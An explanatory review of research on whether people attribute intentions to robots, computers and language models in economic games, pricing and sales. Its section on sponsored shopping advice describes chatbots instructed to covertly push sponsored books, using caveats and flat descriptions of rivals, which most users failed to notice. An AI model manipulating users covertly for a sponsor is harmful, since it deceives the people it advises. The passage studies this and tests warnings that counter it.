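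Making an AI system seem more human does not necessarily make people think it has more of a mind. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 2,400 people used versions of a chatbot that differed in design and in how sociably it talked. They rated the most human-like version as more "humanlike" than the least human-like one, but not reliably as more intelligent, competent or conscious. If suspicion depends on thinking that an agent can form and conceal a plan, a friendlier style alone may do little to make people more suspicious.

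### Whether an act looks like an error or a choice

People who think a fault caused a robot's odd behaviour have no reason to think it means them harm. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested how much this matters by having a guide explain the same dangerous event in two ways. Forty-four students, mostly Dutch, went on two military missions in a computer game. Their guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, was meant to keep them away from explosives. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of them.

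After one explosion, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the guide's benevolence, meaning how far it acted in their interest, on a scale from 1 to 5. The explosions lowered this rating to just over 3. The rating recovered to 3.8 after the guide blamed its sensor but fell further, to 2.7, after it said it had taken the risk deliberately. Ratings of ability partly recovered after both explanations.

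The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, and after the deliberate choice both averaged 2.7 for benevolence. The students seem to have judged both by their intentions. Kox and colleagues had expected them to judge the human more harshly for a deliberate choice and the robot more harshly for an error, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If this finding applies to offers, a robot's main protection from suspicion is that people may take its behaviour for an error, and it loses that protection once they think it acted on purpose.

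The evidence for equal treatment is fairly weak. Only 22 students had each kind of guide, and both guides were characters on a screen. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the human guide averaged only 2.7 and the robot 2.2. The explanations also differed in more than one way. The guide that blamed its sensor also said "I failed to advise you correctly", which may have worked as an apology. The guide that chose the quick route admitted no failure.

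In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people rated a robot as more competent but less benevolent, ethical and transparent when it playfully tricked them while handing something over than when it handed it over normally. They also enjoyed the tricks more than the normal handover, which suggests they didn't think the robot's intentions were very bad.

The parking participants had to work out from the robot's behaviour whether the $10 was an error or a choice. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and Scassellati, gives some idea of what makes people see a choice. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, just stretched its hand. People reacted strongly to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only those whose robot cheated were more likely to see it as having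 agency afterwards. Cheating has an obvious purpose that swearing lacks, because it helps the robot win. People still gave more mental explanations when the parking robots offered an unexplained payment, even though it had no obvious purpose.

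## Economic games against people, computers, robots and language models

In economic games, people's choices affect how much real money they take home, so researchers can see how much people will give up because of their beliefs about a counterpart. By contrast, people lose nothing by telling a researcher that they distrust an imaginary robot. Using money also removes the worry that the goods are faulty, whereas someone who refuses a cookie from a robot may be afraid of the robot or of the cookie.

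### The rules and the payoffs

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum such as $10 with a responder. They split the money that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, but real responders refuse offers of about 20% roughly half the time. Proposers most often offer around half the sum.

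In the trust game, two players move in turn. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so a second player who cooperated gave up 60 cents.

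In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. Karpus and colleagues used these payoffs, in points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 70, other 70 | You 0, other 100 |
| You defect | You 100, other 0 | You 30, other 30 |

You earn 30 points more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if you both defect, you get 30 points each instead of the 70 you would each get by both cooperating.

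A player deciding whether to trust or cooperate has to guess what the counterpart intends. In an ultimatum game, the responder sees the offer before she decides, and a proposer who keeps $9 of $10 isn't hiding his aim. Rejecting that offer can show how she reacts to an intention she considers selfish, but it is weak evidence about whether she looks for hidden intentions.

### What people pay to punish a proposer

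A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. She may want to punish him for choosing an unfair split, or she may dislike ending up with less than he does. If a machine without intentions offers the same split, there is nobody to punish, so only the dislike of inequality remains. On this reasoning, if people reject the split more often from a person than from a machine, the difference measures their willingness to pay to punish an intention.

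Sanfey and colleagues (2003) made the best-known comparison in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. They introduced 19 participants to ten supposed partners, then scanned the participants' brains as they played the responder. Each participant received ten offers from the human partners and the same ten from a computer, in random order. Half were even splits of $10, and the rest gave the responder $3, $2 or $1. Everyone accepted the even splits.

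The published rejection rates and test statistics imply that people rejected 18 of the 38 offers of $2 from human partners (47%) and 6 of the 38 from the computer (16%). They rejected 23 of the 38 offers of $1 from humans (61%) and 13 of the 38 from the computer (34%).

Rejecting $2 costs $2, so we can convert the difference into money:

*extra cost per offer* = (18/38 − 6/38) × $2 = $0.63

On average, people gave up 63 cents more per $2 offer and 26 cents more per $1 offer when a human had made the offer. If the inference is right, they paid this extra money to punish the person for meaning to be unfair.

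The subtraction is valid only if having intentions is the sole difference between a human and a computer. But a human partner, unlike a computer, can also spend the money and feel its loss. People might therefore not punish a computer's unfair offers, whatever they think of its motives.

### Offers from chance, computers and robots

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) varied the source of the offer without using a machine as a player. The offer came from the other player, who would keep the rest of the money, from a third party with nothing to gain, or from chance. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when chance had produced them than when the other player had chosen them.

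This design shows how unclear the computer's role was in the scanner experiment. Participants could have thought of the computer as a kind of lottery, with no aim, or they could have thought that the researchers had chosen its offers, which would make it more like Blount's third party. The second idea is quite plausible because Sanfey and colleagues used a picture of a roulette wheel for a separate set of rounds in which people simply received money. Someone who saw pictures of both the wheel and the computer had a reason to think that the computer did not also work by chance.

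Torta and colleagues reported in 2013 that people rejected more offers from a computer than from either a human or a physical robot. It seems likely that people reject offers for several reasons, some of which apply more strongly to a computer on a desk. If people rejected offers only to punish bad intentions, this result would mean that they saw worse intentions in a computer than in a person, which is hard to believe.

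Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. People also generally treated three kinds of algorithm alike: one that imitated human behaviour, one that tried to maximise its gains and one that came without an explanation. Players who were punishing selfish intentions should have reacted more strongly to the algorithm that tried to maximise its gains. Unless the players overlooked the descriptions, this counts against the idea that they were judging the algorithms by their aims.

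### Trusting machines and taking advantage of them

In the cookie and car experiments, people who suspected a robot tended to refuse its offer. Karpus and colleagues tested whether people who cooperate less with a machine also suspect it more, by recording both what players did and what they expected their counterpart to do. They told participants that the AI system was being developed to reason like a human, and the system in fact copied choices that people had made.

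In the trust game, players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person. Of the second players, 79% had expected a human first player to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI to. First players also trusted the two about equally, with 74% trusting a human and 78% trusting the AI. But when second players had been trusted and could either cooperate in return or take the 100 points, 75% cooperated with a human and only 34% cooperated with the AI.

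These second players had no reason to fear a hidden motive, since the first player had already made its only choice. They took advantage of that choice. According to Karpus and colleagues, people felt guilty when they exploited humans but not when they exploited AI agents.

The result was similar in the prisoner's dilemma, where 49% of players cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI, although their expectations of cooperation did not reliably differ between the two. Among those who expected the counterpart to cooperate, 71% cooperated with the human and 54% with the AI. Players who defected against an AI they expected to cooperate can't have done so to protect themselves from it.

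Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt game to test whether people mistreat AI just because they like beating machines. In this game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but earns only 50 points instead of 100. If people mainly wanted to outdo the AI, they should have been willing to give up those points. But 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. People mostly mistreated the AI when they could profit from doing so.

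The finding that people expect as much cooperation from an AI as from a human is less certain than the finding that they exploit the AI more. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% expected a human to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to, but with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size. The gap in how often second players repaid trust was 41 percentage points, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

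In a 2020 study, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer compared trust in humans and robots using three versions of the trust game. People invested in a human, in a robot, or in a robot whose decision also affected another person. The robots copied choices that humans had made in similar situations. People invested about as much in robots as in humans, but they reported different social emotions afterwards, depending partly on how the outcome affected another person. Even when two people invest the same amount, one may therefore feel betrayed if a person keeps the money, while the other may regret a bad bet if a robot keeps it.

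Experiments with physical robots don't all match these results. Sandoval and colleagues found in 2016 that people cooperated significantly less with a robot than with a human. In 2012, Nishio and colleagues concluded that cooperation didn't depend on whether the counterpart looked like a computer, a humanoid, an android or a person, but that people became more cooperative after talking with a human-like android. People's cooperation could change in these ways without a change in their beliefs about the robot's motives. For example, a conversation might make them reluctant to exploit it.

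### What brain activity can show

Researchers have also used brain imaging to test whether people think about a machine's mind as they play. Kevin McCabe and colleagues reported in 2001 that the most cooperative players in a trust-like game had more activity in prefrontal areas when they played against a person than when they played against a computer. The least cooperative players showed no such difference.

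In a 2004 study by Rilling and colleagues, people played the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma with partners they believed to be humans or computers. Decisions by partners believed to be human activated several brain areas that people also use to reason about what others think. Decisions by supposed computers activated some of the same areas, but usually less strongly. In 2008, Krach and colleagues had people play the prisoner's dilemma with a laptop, a functional robot, a human-like robot and a person. Activity in the medial frontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, two areas that researchers associate with reasoning about minds, was greater when the partner was more human-like. All the partners' moves were random, so the difference can't have come from how they played.

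These results suggest that people think harder about what a partner has in mind when the partner is human, but they don't show what people conclude. The same areas could be active in people who decide that their partner is honest and in people who decide that their partner is trying to trick them. Weaker activity also doesn't prove that people see no mind in a computer. McCabe's players knew that the computer followed fixed probabilities, so they had nothing to work out. They might also have stopped thinking about a human partner who announced the same rule.

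Differences in brain activity don't reliably accompany differences in behaviour either. In a study by Kircher and colleagues, participants showed the usual stronger activity with human partners but cooperated equally often with humans and computers.

Sanfey and colleagues looked at a different area, the anterior insula, which was more active when people received unfair offers from humans than when the same offers came from the computer. People with stronger activity also rejected more of the unfair offers. The researchers reasonably interpret this activity as a sign of anger or disgust, but the insula also responds to pain, hunger and thirst. Its activity alone can't identify an emotion, let alone the motive a person attributed to whoever made the offer. The finding is better evidence that people minded unfair offers from the computer less. If they had been equally upset and merely thought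 it useless to punish a computer, we would expect a smaller difference in the insula.

### Games with language models

The machines in these older experiments mostly just made offers or moves. Language models can also explain their choices, and most people now have some experience with them, so people may no longer treat an artificial counterpart the way they treated a computer in 2003.

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports a result similar to the earlier one. The researchers told 626 people that either another participant or a recently developed AI would divide a dollar with them. Everyone received the same offer of ten cents. Of those told it came from the AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those told it came from a person. People thought the AI's offer was based more on reason than on feeling, and the person's more on feeling than on reason. The researchers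 propose that people respond to a rational opponent by becoming more rational themselves.

But people can see an opponent as rational and still attribute intentions to it. A proposer who calculates that he can keep 90 cents clearly intends to keep them. People may have accepted the AI's offer because they didn't take it as an insult. The researchers also mention other possibilities, such as people not expecting an AI to follow fairness norms. As in the cookie study, participants rated the proposer only after choosing, so their choice may have shaped the ratings.

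*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) found no such gap. In the experiment, 78 students in Osaka bargained over 100 points with another student or with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. A player who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, for up to three stages, but the points lost much of their value at each stage. When the opening offer was below 50 points, the students accepted 85.3% of offers from other students and 86.0% of offers from the model.

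The model offered 40 points nearly every time, though, and people might react differently to an AI that offered them only ten. Among those who rejected an opening offer, all 18 who faced the model made a counteroffer worth less to them than the offer they rejected, compared with 11 of the 15 who faced a human. The result for the model follows almost entirely from the rules, so it is weak evidence that people are especially ready to punish AI. The responder's points kept only 40% of their value in the second stage, so even a player who demanded all 100 would have ended up with 40. Anyone who turned down the model's 40 points and then left it a share was bound to end up with less.

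Other recent experiments have found the opposite of the old gap. In a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), which Fu and colleagues summarise, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans, but rejected offers in their own favour less often when these came from the AI. The second result is closer to the cookie and car experiments, in which people were less suspicious of generosity from a robot. But an ultimatum offer can't conceal a defect, so people who rejected a favourable split from a human may have felt guilty about taking more than half.

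*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,905 people in the main part. An early version of ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants, who received the money. The other player stated the smallest offer they would accept, once for a human proposer and once for ChatGPT. The average minimum was 4.12 out of 10 units for the human and 4.17 for ChatGPT. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to half a percent of the money at stake.

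The table shows how often people rejected unfair splits in the experiments that give comparable figures.

| Experiment | Unfair offer | Rejected from a human | Rejected from a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | $2 of $10 | 47% | 16% |
| Sanfey and colleagues | $1 of $10 | 61% | 34% |
| *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* | $0.10 of $1 | 62.5% | 50.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | Under 50 of 100 points | 14.7% | 14.0% |

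The gap in rejections found in earlier studies appears in some recent experiments but disappears or reverses in others. Fu and colleagues review the bargaining literature and conclude that fairness and similar concerns are often weaker towards AI than towards humans, but also more asymmetric and more dependent on context.

People still tend to be less generous to machines than to other people when making the first move. Student proposers in Osaka offered other students 41.7 points on average and the model 38.2. In Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game, people offered 4.81 of 10 units when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma (49% against 56%) and trusted it less in a trust game (62% against 74%).

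These last results conflict with those of Karpus and colleagues and Schniter and colleagues, who found equal trust in people and machines. One possible reason is that the machines in those studies behaved like people, and Karpus and colleagues had told players that the machine was meant to reason like a person. ChatGPT's users could expect it to behave differently from a person. In a questionnaire afterwards, Dvorak's participants rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. This was accurate for the trust game, in which ChatGPT often kept what the other player had entrusted to it, but not for the prisoner's dilemma, in which it always cooperated.

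Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three and asked them to explain what they expected. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won £3. If everyone reasons it through and expects the others to do the same, everyone picks zero. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

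Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, although players have no reason to cooperate in this game. Both models in fact chose 50. These answers are too few to show how common either belief is, and the students always played the models after playing each other, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they had learned the game. Still, some of the most strategically able students expected goodwill from a machine in a contest for money, and did not assume that a clever opponent would be devious.

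People may also apply different standards to offers from machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. They asked representative samples of British and American adults how socially appropriate various decisions were, and paid them for matching the most common answer. People judged divisions less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, although the most common answer did not change. This was true even of high offers, perhaps because an assistant that gives away its user's money seems to be doing its job badly, rather than being generous like a person who gives away most of her own.

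According to the paper's abstract, people also considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a person's, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this holds for low offers. If people think they are entitled to refuse a machine, they may do so without forming any opinion of its motives.

### Who loses when someone rejects a machine's offer

In many games with a machine, nobody receives the machine's share. Fu and colleagues told some participants that the model's points would not count towards anyone's payment. In another version, where the points could go to a different participant, people accepted 97.6% of the model's unfair opening offers, up from 86.0%. The model's offers were almost identical in the two versions, so a better opinion of its intentions is unlikely to explain the increase. People were probably reluctant to take money from another participant.

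Self-interest is another possible explanation. Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and left them to infer that someone else's might too. A player who thought her payment depended on the AI she was facing had a selfish reason to accept its offers.

In Dvorak's experiment, ChatGPT acted for the person who received its share. Rejecting an unfair offer would punish someone who stood to gain from it and who, in some versions, had chosen to let ChatGPT decide. People were very slightly more demanding with ChatGPT than with a human proposer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that it matters whether the person behind the machine is responsible for its offer or only stands to lose if someone rejects it.

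Dvorak and colleagues could check whether people held delegation against the principal. In some versions the principal chose to delegate the decision to ChatGPT, and in others a random draw delegated it. People who suspect a principal of hiding behind a machine should behave less considerately when the principal chose to use it. They found no significant difference in how considerately people treated ChatGPT in the two cases.

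However, their figures are consistent with some suspicion of people who delegated. On an index of how far people's choices raised payoffs, ChatGPT scored 0.65 and humans 0.69 when the assignment was random. When the principal could choose, ChatGPT scored 0.63 and humans who had decided for themselves scored 0.71, so the gap doubled from 0.04 to 0.08. People may have thought slightly worse of principals who delegated and slightly better of those who decided for themselves.

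When people didn't know whether they were facing ChatGPT or a human, they behaved much as they did towards a human, although they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT often. They would probably have been more cautious if they had been seriously worried about others secretly using AI against them.

*For What It's Worth*, a 2022 bargaining experiment by Erlei and colleagues with 480 participants, let responders choose to face a human, a human with AI support or an autonomous AI. Fu and colleagues report that many preferred a human opponent even when it cost them money. They may have distrusted the AI's motives, but they may also have expected worse offers from it or found a person easier to predict.

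### Whether players believed the cover story

All these comparisons depend on players believing what the researchers told them about their counterpart. Sanfey's participants met their supposed human partners, but the researchers had set the offers in advance so that everyone would see the same range. No participant voiced any suspicion afterwards, and people rejected the supposed human offers about as often as they do in games without deception. Sanfey and colleagues add that disbelief should have weakened people's emotional reactions, which would have made the measured gap between humans and the computer smaller than the real one.

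This argument is convincing for the human partners, but it doesn't establish whether people thought the computer was selecting offers, drawing them at random or relaying the researchers' choices. Someone who thought the researchers had chosen the offers could still have resented an unfair one, but couldn't have punished the researchers by rejecting it, since a rejection would only have saved them money.

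Recent experiments with real language models avoid part of this problem, because the model makes the decisions. Players can still misjudge how it will play. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment expected the models to play in a far more sophisticated way than they did, and couldn't discover their mistake because they played a single round without feedback.

### When punishment is pointless

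People may be angry with a machine and still accept its offer because rejecting it would achieve nothing. Researchers can study this without a machine in the impunity game, where a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared this game with the ordinary ultimatum game. People rejected far fewer offers when the proposer would lose nothing, yet they reported more anger.

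The proposers were human in both games, so their intentions were equally open to blame, and rejections fell because responders had lost the power to punish. Responders also can't really punish a computer that has no use for money, which could explain the gap in Sanfey's experiment. The weaker insula response to the computer suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but rejection rates alone can't show how much of the gap came from the computer's lack of intentions and how much from the inability to punish it.

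Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that about 40% of participants rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, where a rejection doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff. They may have wanted to preserve their self-respect or show their disapproval. Some of those who rejected the computer's offers may have had the same motives, so a rejection doesn't prove that someone attributed an intention to the machine.

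People can also reject a machine's offer for reasons unrelated to blame. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* describes experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which participants gave up money over repeated rounds to try to train an AI to make fair offers.

A better test would keep the consequences of rejection the same and vary only what the machine could have offered. Suppose a language model offers $2 out of $10 on behalf of a real person. In one version it could have offered $5, and in the other $2 was the only possible offer. In both versions, the person it represents would lose $8 if the offer were rejected. If people rejected the offer more often when the model could have offered $5, we could be much more confident that they were responding to the model's choice, though they might still blame the person it represents for that choice.

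### Rating self-interest and harmful intent separately

Even this test would not show whether people thought the model was greedy or malicious. In their research on paranoia, Nichola Raihani and Vaughan Bell developed a simple way to ask about both motives. Participants play the dictator game as recipients. After learning how the dictator divided the money, they rate how much he was motivated by self-interest and, separately, how much he wanted to harm them. People more prone to paranoid thinking attributed more harmful intent to the dictator.

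The two ratings matter because a dictator who keeps everything might want the money, or might want the recipient to have none. Rejections in the ultimatum game don't distinguish between these motives, and neither do statements about a "hidden agenda" like the one in the car experiment. The dictator game also removes the problem of pointless punishment, since the recipient can't reject anything and can only give an opinion.

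No experiment appears to have used this pair of ratings with an artificial dictator. Niszczota and Antoniou came close by putting a language model in the dictator's role, but they asked how appropriate its decisions were, not what motivated them. The method would be easy to adapt. If people see machines as lacking self-interest, they should rate a computer that keeps all the money as less selfish than a person who does the same. They might also rate its harmful intent as low, or they might find spite a more natural explanation once they have ruled out greed. Participants would need to rate the principal separately, as in the car experiment.

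## Consumer experiments and sales systems in use

Most offers people meet while shopping are more ordinary than two dollars for eating a cookie or a nine-to-one split. A taxi fare may be higher than it was that morning, or a hotel may include free breakfast. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) compared how consumers respond to good and bad offers from AI agents and humans.

### When an offer is better or worse than expected

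People were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a human, but they responded more favourably to a human when the offer was better than expected. Garvey and colleagues illustrate this with Uber, which uses software to set its prices. A customer who rides downtown and then finds that the trip home costs three times as much is more likely to pay, and to use Uber again, if an AI made the offer than if a person did. If the trip home is surprisingly cheap, Uber does better when a person makes the offer.

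The researchers explain both results by the weaker intentions people saw behind the AI's offers. People saw less selfishness in the AI than in the human when an offer favoured the seller, and less kindness when it favoured the customer. A machine therefore gets less blame for a bad offer and less credit for a good one.

In the simulated car sale, by contrast, an 85% discount attracted more buyers when a robot offered it. The size of the favour probably explains the difference. A hotel guest can easily believe that a clerk who adds a free breakfast is being kind, but a car buyer can't easily believe that a salesman is giving away $25,000 out of kindness, so she looks for a worse motive. If people read less intention into a machine, they should be less grateful for its free breakfast and less suspicious of its car discount.

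The phantom cost model has no place for gratitude, but we can add one:

*V = B − C − P + K*

Here *K* is the value an offer gains for the recipient because she thinks someone is being kind to her. Suppose a clerk offers a hotel guest a $30 room upgrade and feeling well treated is worth another $10 to her, so the offer is worth $40. If a check-in kiosk offers the same upgrade and she feels only $2 worth of gratitude, it is worth $32. Now suppose the offer is a free month in the best suite, which she values at $3,000. She no longer believes the offer is kind and wonders whether the suite has hidden cameras. If she fears $4,000 worth of harm from the clerk's offer and $2,000 worth from the kiosk's, the clerk's offer is worth -$1,000 to her and the kiosk's is worth $1,000.

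The cookie study only partly supports this. People stopped crediting the man with kindness once he added two dollars, but when the offer was only a cookie, they praised the Nao robot about as often as the man. A cookie may be too small a kindness to show the difference, or some of the people who praised the robot may have found it charming.

Other research agrees with Garvey and colleagues more about good news than about bad. According to Digital Journal's *How does AI make us feel about ourselves?*, a University of Texas study led by Gizem Yalcin Williams found that people were happier to hear good news from humans than from AI, but felt the same about bad news from either. The finding on bad news doesn't necessarily conflict with Garvey and colleagues' results, because they also measured whether people would buy. A customer could be as annoyed by a high fare from an algorithm as by one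 from a person, but be more willing to pay the algorithm's fare because she doesn't think anyone is trying to cheat her.

UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?* describes experiments on people who book a hotel room and then learn that the price has dropped. They reacted better when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was. Professor Choi, one of the researchers, attributes this to people's belief that algorithms lack a mind and are less able to think and carry out intentions.

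The table puts these results next to those of the car experiment.

| What people received | Who got the better response |
|---|---|
| An offer worse than expected | AI |
| An offer better than expected | Human |
| Bad news | No difference |
| Good news | Human |
| News of a price cut after booking a hotel | Algorithm |
| A car at 5% off | No reliable difference |
| A car at 85% off | Robot |

Human sellers' advantage over machines with good offers seems to end somewhere between pleasantly surprising offers and absurdly generous ones. Researchers could find that point by having the same human and machine sellers make offers that range from stingy to absurdly generous.

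The machine's advantage with bad offers is less certain. The Texas result is one reason. Another is that the advantage resembles the gap in older ultimatum games, and that gap has disappeared in some recent games with language models.

### What human features change

Garvey and colleagues also found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI with human features. People responded more favourably to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a service robot with a human-like body and face than when it came from a more machine-like agent. According to the summary in the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience*, people saw the humanised AI as benevolent, which made them more satisfied and more willing to deal with the firm again.

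By the same reasoning, a humanised AI should get more blame for a bad offer. The American Marketing Association warns that customers can become suspicious of a humanised AI when it brings unexpectedly bad news or asks for sensitive information. The abstract of Garvey and colleagues' paper is confusing on this point because it presents humanising an AI as a way both to gain credit for better offers and to reduce blame for worse ones. Stronger perceived intentions should increase blame, and the researchers' summary for managers recommends making AI agents more or less human-like depending on the situation.

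This is hard to reconcile with the parking experiment, in which people explained the android's offer by its beliefs or desires no more often than they did for robots that looked much less human. A human face may make people feel better treated without making them think more about the robot's intentions. But in *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings*, robot salesclerks seemed less sincere when they looked more human. A firm that makes its AI seem more human to get credit for a discount may therefore lose some of that credit if the AI is also trying to sell a product.

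Garvey began the research because he wondered whether people have a blind spot when they negotiate with an AI. He told the University of Kentucky, in *AI bot vs. live agent*, that this blind spot might lead people to accept a worse deal from an AI than they would from a person. A company could exploit this by having software announce price rises and staff announce discounts. Customers could resist by remembering that someone at the company decided what the software should charge. Research on personalised prices gives some idea of how readily customers remember this.

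### Prices that an algorithm sets

Companies sometimes charge people different prices according to their age, gender, race or income. Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz, in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, studied whether consumers mind this less when an algorithm does it. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024), more than 350 people in one of their studies imagined that they were looking for insurance and came across an article revealing that an insurer varied its prices by customers' personal characteristics. Some participants learned that a sales manager set the prices and others that an automated algorithm did.

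People considered this kind of pricing fairer when an algorithm was responsible for it. They felt less judged by an algorithm and thought its decisions were less exploitative and more justified. According to Columbia Business School, people also saw algorithms as impersonal and bound by rules.

Only some of these reasons concern greed. Thinking that an algorithm is less exploitative fits the low self-interest account. Feeling less judged is a separate reason, because a customer may hate the idea of a sales manager looking at her address and deciding that she is poor, even if he gains nothing by it.

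People found the algorithm's prices less exploitative than the manager's, even though the insurer makes the same money either way and somebody there chose to give the algorithm customers' ages and incomes. This suggests that people didn't see the algorithm purely as the insurer's tool. Similarly, buyers in the car experiment didn't shift their suspicion from the robot to the man who employed it.

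The article had already exposed the insurer's method, so participants judged a practice they knew about and did not have to guess at a hidden one. The algorithm's advantage also shrank when the price differences were of a more common, less contentious kind. Salesbot's advantage over Tim, and that of AI sales assistants over human ones, likewise depended on suspicious circumstances. People may care who sets a price or makes a pitch mostly when something about it already bothers them.

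### Shopping advice with a sponsor behind it

A chatbot that recommends products can serve a hidden aim when someone pays for it to favour certain products and nobody tells the customer. The two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* recreated this situation with 2,012 American eBook readers in early 2026. Participants chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading language models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

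When the researchers told the chatbot to push sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and the share who reported noticing bias fell to 14.6%.

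The chatbot's methods help explain why people noticed so little. It praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Shoppers wary of a sales pitch probably watch for too much enthusiasm about one book and are less likely to notice dull descriptions of the others.

In these experiments, a chatbot's advice about a cheap, harmless product didn't make most people look for a motive. They had little to explain, since a shopping assistant that recommends a book isn't being unusually generous. The experiments didn't include a human bookseller, so they can't show that people are less suspicious of a chatbot than of a person.

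The experiments also recorded what people did when they learned about the hidden aim. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among those who had used the search engine, which was not statistically significant, and by about 5 points among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade. Only 30% to 39% of participants had initially kept their book, so the 5-point fall, which the researchers call modest, means that roughly one in seven of them, on balance, gave it up.

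More of the people in the persuasion groups had picked a sponsored book, so they had more reason to feel tricked. It is fairer to compare the search engine with the chatbot that also just listed sponsored books first. The fall for that chatbot was 3.2 points, although only slightly more people had chosen a sponsored book with it than with the search engine. People may resent a hidden aim more in something they have been talking to. But the difference is only two percentage points, and the researchers' explanation presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which may have made the chatbot look worse than the search engine.

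The "Sponsored" label and advance warning barely reduced the chatbot's influence, and nearly two in three people who received them still could not identify which books it was promoting. The researchers suggest that the label gave people information about the book but did not help them recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

Warnings about the chatbot's aims or methods seem to work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a language model's messages. People who saw these warnings changed their beliefs less and trusted the AI's intentions much less. Their trust ratings averaged 3.51, compared with 5.02 for people who saw no warnings, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that chatbots were less persuasive about policy issues when people knew the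 chatbots were meant to persuade.

The subject of the conversation could also explain the difference. People who discover that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion on a policy have a reason to resist, but they may still want to read a novel after discovering that the chatbot is promoting it. A better test would include both a product label and a warning about the chatbot's aims in the same shopping task, and add a human salesperson who gives the same pitch with the same warnings.

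Participants in the policy study also rated statements about the organisation behind the chatbot. On average, they agreed more that organisations using this approach should be publicly accountable (4.37) than that they were untrustworthy (3.07). People can apparently want an organisation to answer for its chatbot without concluding that the organisation is acting in bad faith.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, dealing with a manipulative AI also lowered people's trust in AI in general, whether or not they had seen the warnings. If this carries over to shopping, one dishonest assistant could make customers more suspicious of honest ones, a problem human salespeople also have.

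### Telling customers that the seller is a machine

The best-known evidence from real sales is *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. The calls followed a tight script and, according to a later summary of the experiment, were about loan renewals. Of the customers called by the chatbot, some were never told that it was one, some were told at the start of the call, and others were told later.

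When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. The disclosure changed whom customers thought they were talking to, but because the calls were so highly structured, it can't have changed the chatbot's ability to sell much.

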